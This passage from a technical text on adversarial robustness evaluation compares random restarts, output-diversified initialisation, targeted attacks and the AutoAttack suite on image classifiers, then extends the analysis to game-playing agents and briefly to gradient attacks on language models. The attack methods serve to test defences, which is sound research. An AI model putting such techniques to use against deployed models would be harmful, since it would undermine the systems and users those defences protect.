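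### Testing each example on fresh draws

The success that ended the search may have been luck, so it should not count towards an example's success rate. The tester should save the perturbed image, run the defence on it repeatedly with new random draws, and report the share of wrong answers alongside the same share for the unmodified image.

Suppose the defence misclassifies the unmodified image on 1 of 100 fresh calls. If it misclassifies the perturbed image on 2 of 100, the search probably found a lucky draw, whereas 96 of 100 would show that the perturbation works. With 100 calls, a success rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so detecting small differences takes more calls.

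If the tester has several candidates for an image and keeps the one with the highest success rate, that rate will tend to be too high, because the choice favours lucky results. The tester can correct this by measuring the chosen candidate's rate again with fresh calls.

### What happened to ME-Net under more restarts

The ME-Net defence hides random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest before classifying it. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared an adversarially trained version of the defence with an adversarially trained network that had no random masking. They attacked both on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of 2/255, using BPDA to get past the reconstruction, and counted an image as robust only if every run failed. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent. The single-run figures come from a separate experiment in the same paper.

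| Network | 1 run | 10 restarts | 20 restarts | 50 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 53.5 | 48.7 | 47.2 | 44.8 |
| Adversarial training without masking | 45.1 | 43.4 | 42.7 | 41.7 |

ME-Net stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8.4 points to 3.1. Between 10 and 50 restarts, it lost 3.9 points, while the other network lost 1.7. With larger steps of 4/255 and 8/255, ME-Net again lost more than twice as much as the other network.

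One explanation is that ME-Net's loss has more poor local maxima, so new starting points help the attack more. The other is that each run uses a new mask, which gives the defence another chance to misclassify the image. If a new mask had just a 0.1% chance per run of producing a wrong label, 40 more runs would break 3.9% of the surviving images. In the actual results, the attack broke 8.0% of the survivors for ME-Net and 3.9% for the other network, so repetition at that rate could account for nearly all of the difference.

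The mask affects some of the labels ME-Net assigns. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over ten masks, accuracy under a 100-step attack rose from 53.5% to 56.2%, which could not happen if the label were the same under every mask. But they do not report running the model repeatedly on unmodified images or restarting the attack with a fixed mask, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

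### One success or a reliable example

Lucas and colleagues count a single error in many attempts as a real success, because their attacker can query the system easily and safely and gains a lot from one mistake. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, by contrast, errors from repetition are a side effect of the test, which is meant to find out whether the box contains an adversarial example.

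Both positions are defensible because they apply to different attackers. A spammer can send the same message thousands of times and needs only one copy to get through. Someone trying to fool an identity check may get only one attempt before a guard steps in, so they need an example that works reliably.

Let $s_i$ be the success rate on fresh draws of the best example found for image $i$. If the attacker may submit it $N$ times, robust accuracy over $m$ images is

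$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-s_i)^N$$

With $N = 1$, this is the average accuracy on a single attempt. As $N$ grows, any image with $s_i$ above zero eventually counts as broken, including one that the defence occasionally misclassifies without a perturbation.

$N$ is the number of submissions to the real system, excluding calls made during the search. An attacker with a copy of the model can run thousands of restarts on it and then submit one image. The number of restarts in a test is therefore no basis for choosing how many attempts to allow in the score.

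The choice of $N$ can change which of two defences looks more robust. Suppose the best perturbation for each image fools a randomised defence 30% of the time, while a deterministic defence fails on half of the images.

| Attempts allowed | Randomised defence | Deterministic defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 49% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 50% |

The randomised defence is clearly better against an attacker with one attempt but nearly worthless against an attacker with ten. A threat model for a randomised defence therefore has to include the number of attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker knows about the random draws.

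## Chosen starting points and standard attack suites

Restarts only help if the model's outputs differ meaningfully between starting points. Two uniform random starts differ at almost every pixel, yet the model may give them nearly the same scores. Runs from both can then reach the same local maximum, in which case the second run adds nothing.

### Why uniform starts can be too alike

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured how much a model's output varies across uniform starts. They drew ten uniform starts around each of 100 images, with a budget of 8/255, and compared the scores an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network gave at those starts. The average distance between two lists of scores was 0.38, compared with 6.41 when they chose the starts with their own method.

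Two ordinary PGD steps from each uniform start were not enough to spread the starts out. They raised the average distance only to 0.43 because they pushed every start the same way.

The geometry of the box helps explain the small distance. A uniform start moves the image very little in any one direction, so it hardly changes the scores if they depend strongly on a few directions and weakly on the rest.

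### Output-diversified initialisation

Tashiro and colleagues' method, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), chooses each start by pushing the model's scores in a random direction. Each restart works as follows, where $f(x)$ is the list of scores for the $C$ labels.

1. Draw a uniform random point $x^0$ in the box.
2. Draw a list $w$ of $C$ random weights, one per label, each between −1 and 1.
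3. Take two steps that raise the weighted sum of the scores, projecting back into the box after each:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{k} + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, w^{\top} f(x^{k})\big)\Big)$$

4. Run the ordinary attack from the resulting point, with its usual loss.

If the weight for "cat" is 0.9 and the weight for "dog" is −0.8, the two steps move the image toward a higher cat score and a lower dog score. The next restart draws new weights, so it moves in a different direction. Each step has size ε, so two steps can move a pixel value across the whole box.

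An ODI step takes about as much computation as a PGD step. To keep the comparison fair, Tashiro and colleagues ran two fewer PGD steps whenever they used ODI. They ran 20 restarts with the margin loss on three adversarially trained networks and averaged the results over three trials.

| Network | Steps per restart | Robust accuracy, uniform starts | Robust accuracy, ODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
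| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

On CIFAR-10, ODI broke about 160 more of the 10,000 test images for the same number of gradient computations. The gain on MNIST was negligible. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that ODI helps more on networks with more non-linear layers, where distance between images predicts distance between scores less well. ODI also helped an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation in Euclidean distance, reducing the average perturbation needed on the ImageNet network from 1.58 to 1.32.

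Attacks with uniform starts need far more computation to reduce robust accuracy by the same amount. A carefully tuned PGD attack with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps, or 180,000 gradient steps per image, reduced the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 44.51%. ODI reduced it to 44.45% with 20 restarts of 20 steps, or 400 gradient steps per image.

Tashiro and colleagues found that a single ODI start was sometimes worse than a single uniform one. The weight on the correct label is positive in half of all draws, and in those draws the first two steps move towards images with a higher score for the correct label. ODI therefore helps when the attack is restarted several times and at least one direction turns out to be useful.

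In the earlier example with two scores, the margin loss sent the attack right, away from the adversarial examples, from all but 5% of uniform starts. ODI gives the two scores random weights, and about half of all draws send the first steps left, so one restart succeeds with a probability of about 0.5. Two ODI restarts are therefore more likely to succeed than twenty uniform ones (0.75 against 0.64). The example overstates ODI's advantage because the input is a single number, which can move in only two directions.

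ODI is a better way to use a fixed number of restarts, but it should not replace the single random start in the five-arm comparison. An ODI start depends on the model's gradients, so a difference in results between it and a zero start could come from the new location or from the two extra gradient steps with a different objective. ODI also fails along with the main attack if the scores have no usable gradient.

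### Varying the target instead of the start

The MultiTargeted attack, from a 2019 paper by Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, changes the loss with each restart. It picks a new wrong label $t$ and raises $z_t - z_y$, the difference between that label's score and the correct label's. On CIFAR-10, nine restarts target each of the nine wrong labels once.

Tuned PGD and MultiTargeted both repeat the attack from new starting points, so MultiTargeted's gain comes from its loss, which varies the target. Tashiro and colleagues list both attacks with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps on the same CIFAR-10 network, where PGD left 44.51% robust accuracy and MultiTargeted left 44.03%. On the MNIST network, MultiTargeted was slightly worse, leaving 88.36% compared with 88.21% for PGD.

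The difference was much larger on some other defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared five random restarts of an untargeted attack with nine targeted runs, each aimed at a different wrong label. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models. The gap was between one and four percentage points for most adversarially trained networks, but about 12 points for feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial training, three of the defences with imbalanced gradients. The targeted attack had four more runs per image, but these three defences had withstood 100 restarts of an ordinary PGD attack, so the extra runs probably explain little of the gap.

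MNIST was again different, with the five random restarts doing better than the nine targets on six of the nine models and tying on one. A tester with limited compute therefore can't assume that adding targets always helps more than adding restarts.

In the two-score example, there is only one wrong label to target, so MultiTargeted is the same as the ordinary margin attack and goes the wrong way just as often. ODI uses the same loss but often starts on the correct side.

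### How AutoAttack combines its components

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a tester could run a strong evaluation without choosing settings. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every model and counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds. The starting points described below come from the released code.

| Component | What it does | Runs per image | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
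| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Lowers the probability of the correct label | 1 run of 100 steps | Random point |
| Auto-PGD with a targeted loss | Raises one wrong label's score relative to the correct label's | 9 runs of 100 steps, one per target | Random point |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that produces one wrong label | 9 runs of 100 steps, one per target | Original image |
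| Square | Changes random squares of pixels, without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries | Original image with random stripes |

The nine targets are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. That covers all of them on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. Each combination of attack and target gets one start, so the standard suite has no random restarts in the usual sense. (The paper's introduction speaks of five restarts for each gradient-based attack, but its description of the suite gives the numbers above.)

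Auto-PGD is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. The first step has size 2ε, the full width of the box. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point it has found. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Croce and Hein call going back to the best point a restart, but it happens within a single run and involves no new random draw.

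Auto-PGD's large first steps can partly replace a random start. On the one-pixel loss from earlier, PGD from the original image never escaped the small peak at −0.1 with any step size up to the full budget. Auto-PGD also moves left at first, to −1, but its second step takes it to 0.25 and its third to 1, where it succeeds. On the two-score example it does no better than PGD, because it follows the margin loss to 2 and stays there.

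For its targeted runs, Auto-PGD uses a variant of the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein designed to withstand saturation. The untargeted version divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are those two scores. Multiplying every score by a million leaves the ratio unchanged, so scaling up the scores doesn't make the gradient of this loss vanish, as it can with cross-entropy.

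### What the re-evaluation found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the models and more than 30 for eight.

In the one exception, AutoAttack measured 52.84%, while the original paper had reported 52.81%. That paper used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 1,900 for AutoAttack's three gradient-based components. Using many restarts therefore gave a sound result here, but it took much more computation.

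The next table shows the robust accuracy (in per cent) of four of the models as originally reported, under each component, and under the whole suite.

| Model | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 |
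| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

No single attack in the suite would have been enough. The cross-entropy attack did not expose the weakness of the first two defences. FAB broke no images on k-winners-take-all, where the gradient-free Square attack did best.

Croce and Hein also evaluated randomised defences with a modified suite. They averaged Auto-PGD's gradient over 20 random draws and scored the finished examples by average accuracy over five evaluations, so that a single lucky error could not count as a full success. An adversarially trained ME-Net kept 26.3% accuracy on 1,000 test images. Yang and colleagues had measured 44.8% for ME-Net after 50 restarts, even though they used worst-case scoring, which is harsher on a defence. Better gradients therefore helped the attack more than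 new starting points did.

### Whether AutoAttack is still the standard

AutoAttack remains the usual choice for image classifiers. RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard for robust models, uses it to standardise evaluations (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*). *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's current standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings and mix of attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date.

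Recent results also show why testers prefer AutoAttack to PGD alone. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a method for training on one-step adversarial examples and tests it on CIFAR-10. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the trained network kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

Most changes to the suite reduce its computation or warn of cases it does not suit. The maintainer of its code, fra31, added a version for the ℓ1 norm in March 2021 and automatic checks for unsuitable models that September. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens a model before the main attacks, partly by comparing gradient-based attacks with gradient-free ones. Adaptive Auto Attack stops early on images that look hard to break. According to its abstract, as reproduced by Wizwand, it finds lower robust accuracy than existing methods on nearly 50 defences,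 with about a tenth of the iterations.

Some researchers cut parts of the suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, which it found much less effective on its models, and reduced the number of steps from 100 to 40. Its robust accuracies were about half a percentage point above those on RobustBench. This difference matters little if every model in a comparison faces the same reduced suite, but FAB was the strongest component against a few of the defences that Croce and Hein tested. Melis, Scionis and colleagues argue in *Less is More?* that researchers still know too little about what each component contributes.

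AutoAttack can be too strong to be useful for comparing undefended models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many kinds of image classifier, found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all of those without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. It used a milder attack for its main comparison because such low scores hardly distinguish the models.

Random outputs cause a different problem. In *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the code for a paper on diffusion-based purification, Buntender objects that AutoAttack by default accepts an example after a single successful evaluation. A lucky draw can then stop the attack on an image before it has found a perturbation that works reliably, which makes the defence look stronger when the tester later evaluates the example on fresh draws.

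Gradient masking can still inflate robustness results when the attack suite includes a gradient-free attack. Boytsov and colleagues' front end looked far more robust under the full suite, including Square, than against adversarial examples made for the classifier behind it. Many papers nonetheless rely on the gradient-free attack to guard against masking. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, considers inflated results unlikely because Square needs no gradients, which is reasonable for ordinary adversarial training but too confident as a general rule.

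*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of the same name, argues that a standard suite can mostly estimate robustness accurately if the benchmark restricts which models it accepts. It also invites outsiders to submit adapted attacks, especially where AutoAttack signals that its estimate may be too high. A new defence that falls outside the restrictions needs an attack designed for it.

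### What a separate restart test still adds

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, extra restarts rarely improve much on AutoAttack. It measured 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. With tuned settings and 20 restarts of 150 steps, ODI reached 44.00%, and MultiTargeted reached 44.03% with 180 restarts. On the MNIST network, 1,000 restarts with ODI reached 88.13%, against 88.50% for AutoAttack. (These comparisons assume that both papers attacked the same published networks, which seems likely.)

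Restarts can still help explain AutoAttack's results. On the MNIST network, Square broke more images than any of the gradient-based components, which is one of the five signs of obfuscated gradients. However, the tuned PGD attack with 1,800 restarts reduced robust accuracy to 88.21%, slightly below Square's 88.56%, so the gradients did lead to adversarial examples, though not from every start. Square also beat both Auto-PGD attacks on seven of the other eight MNIST models, and a tester could check those with restarts too.

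The gradient-free component can also need more attempts. When Croce and Hein gave Square ten restarts and twice as many queries per run against k-winners-take-all, accuracy fell from 20.4% to 8.0% on a subset of 500 images. Because they changed both settings at once, the restarts may account for only part of the fall.

AutoAttack also has little chance of breaking images on which gradient attacks rarely succeed. It makes only ten Auto-PGD runs from random starts, and all ten would usually fail on an image that each run had a 1% chance of breaking. On the logit pairing networks, Mosbach and colleagues needed thousands of restarts to break such images. Auto-PGD might have broken them sooner because it takes larger steps and uses different losses, but a tester can't count on that for a new defence.

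AutoAttack's overall score does not show whether an attack failed because of its starting point, since the suite never runs the same attack from both the original image and a random point. A tester who wants the strongest single number should run AutoAttack first. A tester who wants to know why PGD failed still needs the five arms, and can then add restarts of Auto-PGD to check whether AutoAttack's result holds.

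### Searching over attack settings for game-playing agents

Automated suites have begun to spread beyond image classification. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and use it to choose actions. The attacker slightly alters the images the agent sees, and a successful attack lowers the agent's score in the game.

WMAttack searches over attack settings, not over starting points for the perturbation. Each candidate specifies the attack type, the perturbation budget, the number of steps, the number of restarts and a few other choices. For a new game, the method begins with settings that worked on similar games and adjusts them after each trial. Guo and colleagues compared WMAttack with random settings and with a search that adjusts its settings but has no record of earlier games.

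WMAttack reached its efficiency threshold on 87.5% of 104 game-attack pairs (26 Atari games, four types of attack), compared with 52.9% for random settings and 53.8% for the search without a record. The threshold is 90% of the best utility that a method eventually achieves, where utility rewards damage and penalizes running time. The percentages are hard to interpret because, when the best utility is negative, 90% of it is higher than the best itself, so no trial can reach the threshold. For this reason, WMAttack scored 0% on one kind of agent, even though its attacks did considerable damage.

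WMAttack lowered the agents' normalised reward by 1.034 on average, compared with 0.446 for random settings and 0.497 for the search without a record. The perturbation budget was one of the settings being searched, so some of WMAttack's advantage may come from larger perturbations. WMAttack also took longer, at 106 minutes compared with 73 for random settings.

Evidence for the value of a good first guess is mixed. Starting from similar games raised the damage in the first round from 0.445 to 0.770 when the search could adjust its settings, but only from 0.687 to 0.744 when it could not. Guo and colleagues did not test whether random starting points for the perturbation itself were wasteful.

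### Starting points for text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The gradient shows how the loss would respond if those numbers changed slightly. But an attacker who changes text can only replace one token with another, which changes all the numbers by a large amount. Even an exact gradient can therefore predict the effect of a replacement poorly.

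The starting text matters because tokens work in combination. Suppose a text would fool the model if two particular tokens were replaced together, but replacing either alone lowers the loss. A search that accepts only single-token changes that raise the loss will stop before it finds the pair. A 20-token passage with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million single replacements and about 475 billion pairs, so a tester might be able to check all the single replacements but not all the pairs. If the same search starts from a text that already contains one of the two replacements, it needs only one change.

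Text attacks also have no obvious counterpart to a uniform start. A random point within 8/255 of a photograph still looks like that photograph, whereas a random string of tokens is usually gibberish. The tester has to choose which starting texts to allow, and that choice affects the measured robustness, so it belongs in the report alongside the number of restarts.

A failed gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a text model than for an image classifier. Repeating the attack helps, but the chance of success can differ greatly between requests, as it did in the attacks Schaeffer and colleagues studied. The earlier formula for the upper limit after repeated failures applies only if the attempts are independent and draw their starting texts in the same way.
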